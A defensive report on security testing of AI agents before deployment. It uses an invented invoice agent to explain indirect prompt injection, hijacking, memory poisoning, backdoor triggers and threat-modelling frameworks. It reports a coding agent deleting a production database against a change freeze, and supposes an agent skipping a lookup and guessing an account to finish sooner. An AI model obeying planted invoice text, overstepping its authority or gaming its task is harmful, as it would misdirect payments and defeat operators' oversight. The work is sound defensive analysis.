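# Security Evaluation of AI Agents Before Deployment

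## AI agents and the parts of a security evaluation

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a task by calling tools, reading data and taking actions. A pre-deployment security evaluation systematically tests whether an attacker could turn the agent against the organisation that runs it. The evaluation takes place before the agent gets access to the organisation's documents, tools and accounts. Much of the work resembles ordinary software security testing, but the component under attack is a language model, which receives its instructions as plain text through the same channel as text written by strangers.

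### One action, step by step

Later sections use an invented example in which a company runs an agent that reads emailed invoices, looks up the suppliers and drafts payments. A person in the accounts department then approves or rejects each payment.

Suppose an invoice for office chairs arrives by email. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and runs its loop of actions. It first assembles a single text containing the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), a description of each tool, any relevant notes from memory, and the email, then passes this text to the model. The model can only output text, and here it outputs a request to run the supplier lookup with the name on the invoice. The harness checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs the lookup under the agent's own login, adds the result to the text and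 calls the model again. This time the model requests a draft payment, specifying the amount and the account. The harness creates the draft, may save a note to memory that this supplier now bills quarterly, and stops.

The model never touches the bank or the supplier database. It sends requests to the harness, which carries them out, and a request that the harness refuses has no effect on either system. Memory needs separate attention because it carries text from one job into the next, so a bad note from Monday can distort a payment on Thursday. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, uses the term "memory poisoning" for planting such a note deliberately.

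Permissions are easy to mistake for instructions. Telling the model in the system prompt to draft payments and never send them is an instruction, whereas giving it a login that cannot send payments is a permission. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business AWS and the security training organisation SANS regard prompt instructions as suggestions. They consider the real control to be "default-deny", under which the system refuses every action not expressly allowed. Instructions are still useful. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends telling agents clearly what their task covers and, as a separate measure, limiting their access to what the task requires.

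The official definition of an agent matches this description. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software", another name for the harness, that equips the model with tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software that coordinates them. NIST limited its questions to agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves, excluding chatbots that do not act autonomously. The invoice agent meets this criterion, though only modestly, because it leaves a draft payment in the payment system that a person must still release.

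### Text from strangers

A plain chatbot takes input only from its user, so anyone who tricks it into an improper answer is the user. Security researchers call this direct prompt injection. An agent also reads text from people who have no authority to instruct it. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page. Chhabra and colleagues explain that the attacker is whoever owns or supplies the outside material, and the user may be innocent. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) also lists documents, support tickets and the results of tool calls as possible carriers. Images and audio can carry instructions too, which matters to companies that receive invoices as scans.

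In a harmless example, someone sends the company an ordinary invoice with an extra instruction in small print for any software that processes it to put the name of a fruit in the payment's reference field. If the agent then drafts a payment with the right supplier, the right sum and the word "mango" as the reference, the sender has made it carry out a task of the sender's choosing. The injection is the attempt to do this, and agent hijacking is the result when the attempt succeeds.

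Usage varies. The *Technical Blog* on hijacking evaluations from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) applies "agent hijacking" to the attack itself and treats it as a type of indirect prompt injection. The blog describes the basic unit of a test as a legitimate "user task" paired with a malicious "injection task" that the agent meets along the way. In the mango case the agent completes both, so a tester who checked only whether the payment was correct would see nothing wrong.

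The same mechanism becomes theft if the fruit is replaced with a different bank account. In CAISI's experiments, which used a public test suite called AgentDojo, the agent often followed planted instructions to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, or to download and run an untrusted program. The agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which has long since been superseded, so the result doesn't show how often a current agent would comply. But CAISI traces the problem to a weakness that remains in current agents, which generally have to combine trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single input. Computer systems that fail to separate the two have long been open to attack.

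Invoices illustrate the difficulty because legitimate ones also contain requests. A real supplier may ask the customer to disregard last month's bill or to pay into a new account. The agent has to act on some of this text and ignore the rest. Developers train models to prioritize the developer's instructions over any found in the data, an approach that NIST lists as "instruction hierarchy". This training only makes a model more likely to follow that order of priority, so testers have to measure how reliably it does so under attack.

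The problem also affects deployed products. Chhabra and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's assistant Copilot that came to light in mid-2025. A crafted email could make Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. Copilot was exposed because it read incoming mail, had access to private data and had a way to send that data out. Many people would call Copilot a chatbot, but an assessor should look for these properties in any product, whatever its label. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August 2026 criminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools to use against agents.

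### Three questions that people confuse

Suppose the invoice agent drafts a payment to the wrong account. An attacker may have planted an instruction in the invoice, or the agent may have skipped the supplier lookup and guessed the account number because that finished the job sooner. The first possibility raises the question of whether an attacker can misuse the agent, and the second whether the agent will misbehave unprompted. A third question is whether the agent could help someone attack other people or companies, for example by writing fraudulent invoices or breaking into another firm's network.

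Official documents group these questions differently, which is one source of the confusion. NIST's request for information treats both attacks on agents and misaligned behaviour by uncompromised models as security risks, but leaves out the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA treats misbehaviour separately, defining a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A footnote classes actions that result from a prompt injection as *instructed*, since an adversary directed them. A hijacked invoice agent would therefore not count as a control incident on that ground alone, even if the company lost a lot of money. A separate literature covers help for attackers and includes tests of hacking ability. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST invites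 comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra capability that a person gains from using AI.

An answer to one question does not carry over to the others. A model that is poor at hacking can still forward a confidential file when an email contains an instruction to do so. An agent that always follows its instructions may be easy to hijack for that reason, if it cannot tell whose instructions they are. Chhabra and colleagues describe a borderline case, unintentional prompt injection, in which ambiguous wording from an innocent person overrides the system's directions. No attacker is present, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness.

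In this report, pre-deployment security evaluation deals with attackers. These include attackers who tampered with the model before the company got it, by poisoning its training data or planting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen signal), but most of the methods in the following sections address those who attack the finished agent through what it reads.

### The four parts of an evaluation framework

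Some published frameworks offer only a list of threats, while others provide software that runs attacks. A complete evaluation needs a vocabulary, a threat model, a test suite and an assessment procedure, and an organisation will often have to take these from different publishers.

The vocabulary, a shared set of names for threats, lets two testers who find the same flaw file it under the same heading, and it gives a team a list to check for anything it has overlooked. NIST (2026), announcing a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes the aim as "a common language" on which later standards and practice guides can build. The previous edition added an index so that people could refer to individual attacks, and Vassilev, one of its authors, expected this to help companies build products that check compliance. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*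 (2025) argues that the NIST taxonomy, the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques and the top-ten lists from the security foundation OWASP each cover only part of the field. Cisco was presenting its own framework, so it had a reason to look for gaps.

To work out which threats apply to its agent, a company needs a threat model as well as a vocabulary. A threat model is a description of who might attack, what they can reach, what they know and what they want. For the invoice agent, one attacker is an outsider who can send an email, cannot see the system prompt and wants a payment to go to their own account. Another is a dishonest employee who can edit supplier records and probably knows more than the outsider. A team without a threat model may spend a week testing attacks through web pages that the agent cannot open, and never test attacks through the supplier database.

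The test suite is a fixed collection of tasks, attacks and success checks that turns threats into repeatable tests. In the mango case, the task is to process the invoice, the attack is the line of small print, and the check is a short program that searches the reference field for the word "mango". Because the suite does not change between runs, a team can compare this month's agent with last month's. The drawback is that fixed attacks become outdated. CAISI found that an agent that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor was still vulnerable to new ones that testers had written specifically for it.

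The assessment procedure covers everything else: which version of the agent to test and in what environment, how long testers may revise their attacks, who or what judges success, and which results should block release. These choices can change the outcome even when the suite stays the same. A language model may respond differently to the same input each time, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. CAISI points out that an attacker who can easily repeat an attempt is more likely to succeed eventually. Two teams testing the same agent with the same suite can therefore report different figures if one tries each attack once and the other tries it many times.

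### What "model-agnostic" promises

A method is model-agnostic if an evaluator can use it unchanged whichever AI model drives the agent. This is possible because the evaluator can place material where the agent will read it and record which tools the agent then calls, without access to the model's internal workings. In a study of 14 models, Salbego describes one such procedure, which revises its attacks as it goes and isolates one variable at a time. This matters to companies because suppliers replace their models every few months, and a procedure that depended on one model would soon be useless.

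The procedure can be reused for different models, but each result applies only to the system under test, meaning the exact combination of model, harness, tools, data and permissions that the evaluation examined. Even a new version of the same model can change the result. When CAISI compared two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the later one was significantly more robust against the attacks that testers already knew. Changes elsewhere in the system can matter as much. If the company let its invoice agent release payments below €500 without approval, the model would be no easier to fool, but a successful attack would now move money instead of producing a draft that an accountant might catch. A model developer's published score for resistance to prompt injection is therefore useful evidence when choosing a model, but it cannot replace a test of the agent that the company has built around it.

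Researchers do not yet fully know how much results vary with each component. In January 2026 NIST was asking developers and researchers how threats differ with the model's capability, the scaffolding, the tools, the hosting arrangement and the use case, and whether the effectiveness of defences varies in the same way. Until good general answers exist, the cautious course is to retest after any of these factors changes.

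### History and changes of name

Agent-specific frameworks are recent. In 2023 OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its list of common web security flaws, published a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. The hijacking experiments on CAISI's blog followed in January 2025. In March 2025 NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a new edition of its taxonomy that includes material on agents and indirect prompt injection. By December 2025 OWASP also had a list for agentic applications, which Cisco's report cites alongside the older one. NIST issued its request for information on agent security in January 2026. Its latest draft taxonomy, released on 9 November 2026 and open for comment until 18 December, concentrates on attacks on agentic systems and gives them their own index.

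CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). On 29 September 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and US documents since October use "super intelligence (SI)". NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the centre's new name, although older items on the page still use CAISI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use "AI". Outside government, "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the new documents use the term for what was previously called AI. The definition of an "SI agent" from NIST, NSA and CISA repeats, almost word for word, NIST's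 January definition of an AI agent.

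## Choosing a shared vocabulary of threats

Suppose two testers examine the invoice agent a month apart, and each gets it to draft a payment to the wrong account by planting a line of text in a scanned invoice. One reports "prompt injection" and the other "document fraud". The security team opens two tickets and cannot tell whether the second test found anything new. With a shared vocabulary, both testers would use the same label, and the team could also spot gaps in the testing. For example, if twelve findings concern incoming documents and none concern the agent's memory, the team can check whether the memory is sound or was never tested.

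The four vocabularies that come up most often are OWASP's list for agents, NIST's taxonomy, MITRE ATLAS and Cisco's framework. They differ on what counts as one threat, so the choice affects how a company counts its findings.

### OWASP's ten categories

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. A month later, the list's chair defined each category and gave an example of it in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026). The definitions below are condensed from that work.

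| Category | Plain definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do. | EchoLeak, the email that made Copilot leak data |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent does harm with a tool it has permission to use. | An agent treats valid records as old and deletes them. |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with more authority than its task calls for. | A powerful access token leaks from one agent to a humbler one. |
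| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent relies on a tool, prompt, model or outside agent that someone has tampered with. | A connector to the code-hosting site GitHub returns output that steers the agent. |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code. | Auto-GPT, an early agent, ran a script from an attacker's web page. |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false information that the agent later relies on. | Planted text in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini skewed its answers weeks later. |
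| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker can forge, alter or replay messages between agents. | A fake agent copies a real one's description and receives its messages. |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault or attack spreads through connected agents and grows. | A false alarm leads defence agents to shut down a healthy network. |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent too much. | A finance worker approves a fraudulent supplier payment. |
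| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own. | A coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database. |

The list came out of a large consultation. The launch announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, credits hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments on an early public draft. A review board of outside experts included members from NIST, Microsoft's AI red team, Cisco and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos says the organisations consulted included JPMorgan, Airbus and AWS. The contributors could also build on an earlier, longer OWASP taxonomy of agent threats. This process is a good way to learn what practitioners worry about, but it is less suited to establishing how often each threat occurs, and the announcement gives no incident counts.

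Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach a named case to only six of the ten categories, though they write that "these are not theoretical risks". For the other four, ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09, the examples in the table are scenarios. A company with one agent and no inter-agent messages could reasonably spend little time on ASI07.

The categories also overlap. Workflow hijacking appears in Sotiropoulos's short definitions of ASI01, ASI02 and ASI10, so a tester cannot choose between them by looking at the damage. It is more useful to ask what went wrong inside the agent. ASI01 fits if the agent pursued the attacker's aim, while ASI02 fits better if it kept its original aim and used a tool badly. In a real attack, ASI01 often leads to ASI02.

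OWASP's older list covers applications built on language models in general. Its 2025 edition includes prompt injection, system prompt leakage and "excessive agency", the risk that comes with letting a model choose and call tools. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they wrote the agent list to go into more depth than the entry on excessive agency does. For a chatbot with no tools, the older list is probably the better fit.

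### NIST's questions about an attacker

OWASP sorts threats mainly by what goes wrong. The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy instead classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the life-cycle stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The November 2026 draft, SP 2400-102 E2026, keeps the same hierarchy.

The stage separates attacks on training, such as slipping bad examples into a model's training data, from attacks on a deployed system, such as emailing a doctored invoice. The goals follow the traditional divisions of computer security. An availability attack stops people from using the system, an integrity attack makes it work against its intended purpose, and a privacy attack extracts information. For generative AI, the 2025 index adds headings for misuse and for supply chain attacks.

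Capabilities are what the attacker controls. For predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, NIST lists six, including control of training data, control of the model itself and the ability to send it queries. These need some adapting for agents. For example, the invoice sender can give the agent text to read but, unlike someone querying a model, may never see the reply.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the system, to "black-box", where the attacker knows little or nothing. Testers study white-box attacks to see how the system fares in the worst case. The attacker's knowledge is worth recording even in a short report, because a failed attack is much more reassuring if the attacker had read the agent's system prompt than if the attacker was guessing.

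Each attack in the 2025 index has a number. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, and it appears under availability, integrity and privacy because the same method can serve all three goals. That index had branches for predictive AI and generative AI but none for agents, and the report's section on agents took up less than a page. The new draft includes an index of attacks on agents, which NIST says enables "fine-grain referencing", so a test report or supplier contract could cite a particular attack by its entry. When presenting the 2025 index, Vassilev also mentioned a future software interface to the taxonomy, which would let testing tools look up the labels. The draft is still open for comment, so a team that cites it now should expect entries to change.

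NIST excludes failures that involve no adversary from its taxonomy, and leaves conventional attacks on the platforms that host AI to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. It describes its terms as a starting point and does not claim that they are complete.

### Two catalogues of technique

MITRE, an American non-profit, is best known in security for ATT&CK, a catalogue of how intruders operate inside computer networks. Its ATLAS matrix applies the same format to AI systems, listing tactics (the attacker's aims at each step) and techniques (the ways of achieving them). Security teams that use ATT&CK can read ATLAS without much training.

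ATLAS relies on documented attacks, which keeps speculation out but means the catalogue can't include an attack until it has happened or someone has demonstrated it. In December 2025, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* listed agent coordination as one of ATLAS's gaps. ATLAS also prescribes no controls, so a team that finds its problem there has to look elsewhere for the fix.

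Cisco's own framework goes into more detail. Version 1 had 19 objectives (why someone attacks), 40 techniques (how) and 112 subtechniques (variants of each technique). The lowest level is procedures, the exact steps and tools of an attack, which Cisco did not try to list because they change too quickly. A separate part covers 25 kinds of harmful content, from hate speech to unauthorised medical advice, most of which are irrelevant to an invoice agent.

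Nine months later Cisco released version 2. Version 1 had separated prompt injection from jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* reports that this distinction was hard to apply, and that five researchers asked to sort the hardest attacks would probably give different answers. The overlap also degraded the labels that Cisco used to build its detectors. Version 2 therefore puts both kinds of attack under Goal Hijacking and preserves the differences at lower levels.

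The version 2 release also describes "constitutions", Cisco's term for written specifications that define each category's scope, distinguish it from neighbouring categories and give examples of what falls inside and outside it. Cisco argues that no human labeller can keep such a long definition in mind, but an AI model can apply all of it to every case. The rules distinguish, for example, an agent that strays briefly and corrects itself from one that carries on until it does harm. A correction by the user doesn't count as the agent's own. If someone fully reverses the damage, the label for the outcome may be removed, but the record that the agent exceeded its authority stays.

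Cisco also reused its numbers. OB-002 meant Jailbreak in version 1 and means Agentic Autonomy Failures in version 2. AITech-2.1 was the jailbreak technique and is now Excessive Agency. Even within the version 1 report, AITech-1.3 is Multi-Agent Prompt Injection in the main text and Goal Manipulation in the appendix. OWASP has a milder version of this problem, since ASI01 still appears as "Agent Behavior Hijack" in one place in Sotiropoulos's slides. A label in a test report needs the edition beside it because the same label may mean something else a year later.

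### One poisoned invoice, four classifications

An outsider emails the company an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to use a different bank account. The agent drafts the payment, the accountant approves it, and the company loses the money.

The attack fits three categories on OWASP's list. The most obvious is ASI01, because the text changed the agent's aim. ASI02 also applies because the agent did the damage through a payment tool it was authorized to use, and ASI09 applies because a person approved the draft with little scrutiny. Sotiropoulos gives a very similar example for ASI09, in which a poisoned memory entry leads an assistant to report that a supplier payment meets company policy. That example would fit equally well under ASI06. Using several labels for one event helps the team repair the agent, because each suggests a different fix: screening the invoices, restricting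 the tool to accounts on the supplier record, and redesigning the approval screen. But testers will count findings inconsistently, with one logging three where another logs one, unless the team agrees to name a primary category and list the rest as contributing.

NIST's 2025 index has one entry for the hidden text, NISTAML.015 under integrity violations, and none for the accountant's mistake. If the hidden instruction had been to reveal the supplier list instead of to make a payment, the same entry number would apply, but under privacy.

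An analyst using ATLAS would break the incident into steps: how the text reached the model, how the agent came to call the payment tool, and what loss followed. This suits an investigator who wants to know where a defence could have interrupted the attack.

Cisco's version 1 has a category for almost every detail. It classifies the invoice as Goal Hijacking, then Indirect Prompt Injection, then Instruction Manipulation, and the altered account number could also count as Parameter Manipulation under Tool Exploitation. Version 2 adds an explicit rule that when a poisoned document gives the agent its new direction, the result counts as Goal Hijacking, no matter how much the agent's later behaviour resembles drift.

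Small changes to the story show where the vocabularies differ. None of the publishers has classified this invented case, so the table applies their definitions to it.

| What happened | OWASP | NIST, 2025 index | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice text changes the account on a draft | ASI01, also ASI02 | Indirect prompt injection, under integrity | Goal Hijacking |
| Invoice text makes the agent send out the supplier list | ASI01, also ASI02 | Indirect prompt injection, under privacy | Goal Hijacking, also Data Exfiltration via Agent Tooling |
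| The agent stores the false account and pays into it next quarter | ASI06 | Indirect prompt injection, under integrity | Goal Hijacking, also Memory System Persistence |
| The agent skips a required lookup and guesses the account, with no attacker involved | ASI10, loosely | Outside the taxonomy | Reward Hacking (version 2) |

The last row matters most for a security evaluation because it separates attacks from malfunctions. OWASP's ASI10 (Rogue Agents) covers both agents that someone has compromised and agents that went wrong unaided. Cisco separates the two on the grounds that they call for different controls. OWASP files the Replit case under Rogue Agents. Cisco describes what is evidently the same event, in which a coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes, but calls it Excessive Agency because the agent overstepped its authority without any attacker.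 NIST's taxonomy excludes the event because no attacker was involved, though it would come close to a "control incident" as defined by NIST, NSA and CISA. A company that wants its security figures to count only attacks should therefore split ASI10 in two before using it.

### Scoring the frameworks

In March 2026, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty tried to measure how much of the field each framework covers. Their paper, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 frameworks against threats to systems in which several agents share tools, memory and messages. They wrote it in response to NIST's January request for information.

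They first compiled an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. They then instructed a generative AI model to go through it, propose threats, and explain why each differed from the known risks of a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them and revised or removed the weak ones. The researchers grouped the threats into 193 main items in nine categories and scored every framework on each item using a three-point scale.

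OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage, with 126 of the 193 items (65.3%) scoring 2 or 3, the threshold for counting as covered. Only 28 items (14.5%) received the top score. MITRE ATLAS reached 52.8% coverage. OWASP led on the design of agents, while a toolkit from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office led on their development and operation. Across all 16 frameworks, the weakest category was non-determinism, the tendency of a model to respond differently to the same input. It averaged 1.231, while the researchers had expected at least 2. Five items got no coverage from any framework.

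Nguyen and colleagues also state that no framework covers a majority of the items in any single category. This seems to conflict with OWASP's 65.3% coverage of all the items, because a framework that covers at most half of each category cannot cover more than half of the total. Both statements can be true only if the one about categories uses a stricter measure, possibly the top score alone.

The percentage measures how far a framework's documents address a list of threats that an AI model drew up and one person checked. A different model or reviewer would have produced a different list and probably a different ranking. The list deliberately leaves out single-agent risks, so the result is less relevant to a company with one invoice agent than to one with twenty agents passing work to each other. Every threat counts equally, whether criminals already exploit it or nobody has seen it, which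 works against ATLAS because it adds threats only after cases are documented. The 65.3% score is for the whole OWASP initiative, which has published a threat taxonomy and a threat-modelling guide as well as the Top 10. A team that adopts only the ten headings may not get the same coverage.

The comparison in version 1 of Cisco's report disagrees with the one by Nguyen and colleagues. Cisco graded frameworks "yes", "partial" or "no" on seven dimensions. It gave ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, where Nguyen and colleagues found that ATLAS covered half the items. Cisco gave its own framework "yes" on all seven. Such scores depend heavily on how generously the scorer interprets each framework, so a gap of ten or twelve points between two frameworks is a weak reason to choose one over the other.

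None of this measures whether people who use the vocabulary agree with each other, which was the original reason for having one. A direct test would give several testers the same incident reports and count how often they pick the same label. Cisco's remark about its five researchers suggests that agreement may be low.

### Mapping in place of testing

Some frameworks also recommend defences, but the evidence for them is often weaker than it appears. For example, MAAIS, a layered security framework for agents, was validated by mapping its parts to an existing framework. The validation did not include attacking agents to test whether the layers protected them. Many other frameworks have the same kind of support.

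The objection to mapping is that it can be circular. If a framework is judged sound because it matches a second one, the match won't reveal a blind spot they share. The publishers aren't fully independent either. Apostol Vassilev, the first-named author of NIST's taxonomy, sits on OWASP's review board, as does Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, who co-wrote NIST's 2025 edition. Their involvement presumably improved both documents, but it also means that agreement between the documents is not independent confirmation. The problem is more serious for defences. NIST points out that widely used machine learning algorithms come with no proofs of security, and that people adopt most protections because they appear to work in practice. Only an attack on a particular agent can then show whether a protection works on it.

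Mapping is still a quick way to check whether a vocabulary leaves threats out and whether it matches the terms other people use. Those are the right tests of a vocabulary, which can't stop attacks itself. A team can sort last quarter's tests under OWASP's ten headings in an afternoon and find that none of them covered ASI06. A supplier whose customer wants OWASP labels and whose auditor wants NIST numbers can report the same test under both. OWASP made such links an explicit goal, and Sotiropoulos lists connections to its older top ten and to AIVSS, a scheme for scoring the severity of flaws. Cisco relates its categories to articles of the EU AI Act for similar reasons. Vendors misuse mapping when they offer it as evidence that an agent is secure.

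OWASP's list is the sensible place for the invoice company to start because it is short enough for the accounts department to read and its categories cover the approval step, where a person can still stop the payment. Testers can add the NIST entry to each finding to record the attacker's goal, along with a line on what the attacker knew. Cisco's rule about poisoned documents can help when people disagree about whether the agent went off course on its own or someone manipulated it.

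## Writing the threat model

Once the invoice company has chosen a vocabulary, it can write its threat model by working out which attacks could reach its agent and what damage each could do. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer guide to agent threats, divides this work into four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did the job well enough.

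Published guides give much the same steps for answering the first two questions, though the order varies. The team describes the system, lists its assets, marks the trust boundaries, states what an attacker can reach and know, and decides what counts as a loss.

### The five steps on the invoice agent

The description should cover the agent as it actually runs. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns against relying on simplified design documents. Its questions cover how the software assembles the prompt, which outside data it takes in, which tools the agent can call and how the system enforces human approval. The invoice team would trace one invoice from the mailbox through the harness and the model to the supplier lookup, the draft payment, the memory and the accountant's approval screen.

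The assets to protect are money, the supplier bank details, the agent's login and memory, and the accountant's trust in the drafts. Microsoft includes trust because teams often under-protect abstract assets. It also recommends deciding early which actions the system must never take. The invoice agent must never release a payment or edit a supplier's bank details.

The trust boundaries come next. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines a trust boundary as a point where data, instructions or requests pass between components with different privileges or trust assumptions. The receiving component has to check for itself what authority they carry. The paper's threat model has seven such points: from the user to the model, from outside content to the model, from the model to its tools, and from the agent to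 files, to the environment where it runs commands, to memory and to other agents. The invoice agent runs no commands and talks to no other agents, so it doesn't need those two boundaries. It does need one that isn't on the list, between the agent and the person who approves its work.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives three questions an analyst can ask at each boundary: what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two? For an emailed invoice, the data is the text and images, the operation is the creation of a draft payment, and the component is the harness code that builds the prompt and checks the model's requests.

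Attackers differ mainly in what they can access. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes five classes: an outsider who uses the agent's public channels, someone who controls content the agent reads, a supply-chain attacker, an insider, and someone who has taken over an outside service the agent relies on. For example, someone who sends a fraudulent invoice controls content the agent reads and never needs to log in. The threat model should also state what it excludes. Lazer and colleagues, for example, exclude attackers who already have administrative access or stolen credentials, so their results don't apply to attacks that use a stolen password.

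Dehghantanha also assumes that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, which simplifies the work. The team can then trace what would happen if the model were fooled, and wait until testing to measure how often it is.

The last step is to define a loss precisely enough that two testers would agree on whether it occurred. Lazer and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when its unauthorised effect occurred. In their prompt injection tests, they also recorded separately whether the agent opened a secret file and whether the file's contents appeared in its answer. The invoice company should likewise record a draft payment to the wrong account and a released payment as different losses, because the draft shows that the attack worked on the agent even if the accountant happens to reject it.

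| Entry point | Attacker and access | Possible loss | Question for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed invoice or scan | Outsider who can send any text or image but cannot see the system prompt | Draft payment to the attacker's account | Can invoice text make the draft's account differ from the one on the supplier record? |
| Supplier database | Dishonest employee who can edit records and knows the approval routine | Payment to a false account that the lookup confirms | Does the accountant learn that the account changed recently? |
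| Memory | Outsider whose earlier invoice left a note | Errors in later payments | Can text from one invoice affect how the agent handles another? |
| Supplier lookup tool | Someone who has tampered with the tool or its updates | False details, or theft of the supplier list | Does the agent obey instructions in a lookup result? |
| Approval screen | Outsider who can influence the draft's wording or send many invoices | Approval of a fraudulent payment | How often do approvers catch a planted wrong account, including on a busy day? |

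The last row draws on OWASP's example threat models. In one, a hijacked assistant swaps a supplier's bank details for the attacker's, and the user makes the transfer. In another, an agent processes expense claims, and an attacker floods the reviewers with thousands of minor requests until they approve large frauds without looking. Each row links an entry point to a consequence because a plain list of threats hides the path between them. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attack can enter at one boundary, corrupt something else and do its damage in a third place.

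### MAESTRO, layer by layer

A team that follows an invoice through the system will probably miss whatever the invoice never touches, such as the server, the logs and the software libraries. In February 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a method for finding these gaps. The method, described in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each. The right-hand column below applies these threats to the invoice agent.

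| Layer | What it covers | One threat from Huang's list | On the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Foundation models | The AI model itself | A hidden trigger in the model | A chosen phrase makes the model ignore the supplier record |
| 2 Data operations | Databases, document stores and retrieval | Tampering with stored data | Someone edits a supplier's account number |
| 3 Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building the agent | Malicious code in a library | The library that reads scans alters the figures |
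| 4 Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, containers and cloud services | An intruder moves from one machine to others | An intruder on the server steals the agent's payment login |
| 5 Evaluation and observability | Testing, monitoring and logs | Sensitive data leaks through logs | Staff outside accounts can read bank details in the logs |
| 6 Security and compliance | Controls across all the other layers, including AI agents that do security work | An attacker evades a security agent | A doctored invoice passes an AI fraud filter |
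| 7 Agent ecosystem | The point where agents meet users, business applications and other agents | An attacker manipulates the agent's goal | Invoice text redirects a payment |

After working through the layers separately, the analyst asks how a weakness in one could affect the others. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the container that runs the agent (Layer 4) and plants false data in its data store (Layer 2), which corrupts the model at its next update (Layer 1). The invoice company rents its model and does not retrain it, so a similar attack there would not change the model. Instead, an intruder on the server would edit the agent's memory, and the agent would then draft payments to a false account. The team then rates each threat by likelihood and impact, plans defences, and updates the threat model as the system changes.

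OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies MAESTRO to an agent that handles expense claims. *Case Studies*, a community summary of that guide, calls one chain of events the most dangerous. The model invents an expense rule, the retrieval system finds policy passages that seem to support it, and the agent approves the claim. This can happen without an attacker, but the summary notes that a claimant could exploit the same weakness by wording an expense so that the search returns a lenient passage.

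The layers are less reliable for classifying flaws. Huang lists tool misuse under Layer 7, whereas *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by Bishop Fox, a company that sells security testing, puts it under Layer 4. It also assigns excessive permissions to Layer 6 in one passage and Layer 4 in another. Two analysts could easily file the same flaw under different layers, so the invoice team should use the layers to look for omissions and keep its OWASP categories for counting findings.

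MAESTRO layer numbers, like Cisco's labels, need a version beside them because the numbering is changing. Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, expands the seven layers to ten. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), which describes the underlying architecture, assigns Layers 1 to 3 to infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, Layers 4 to 7 to agency, environment and execution, and Layers 8 to 10 to governance and accountability.

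### Does an agent defeat STRIDE?

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed in the 1990s, is the method many software teams already know. The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and looks for six kinds of threat at each trust boundary. On the invoice agent they might be:

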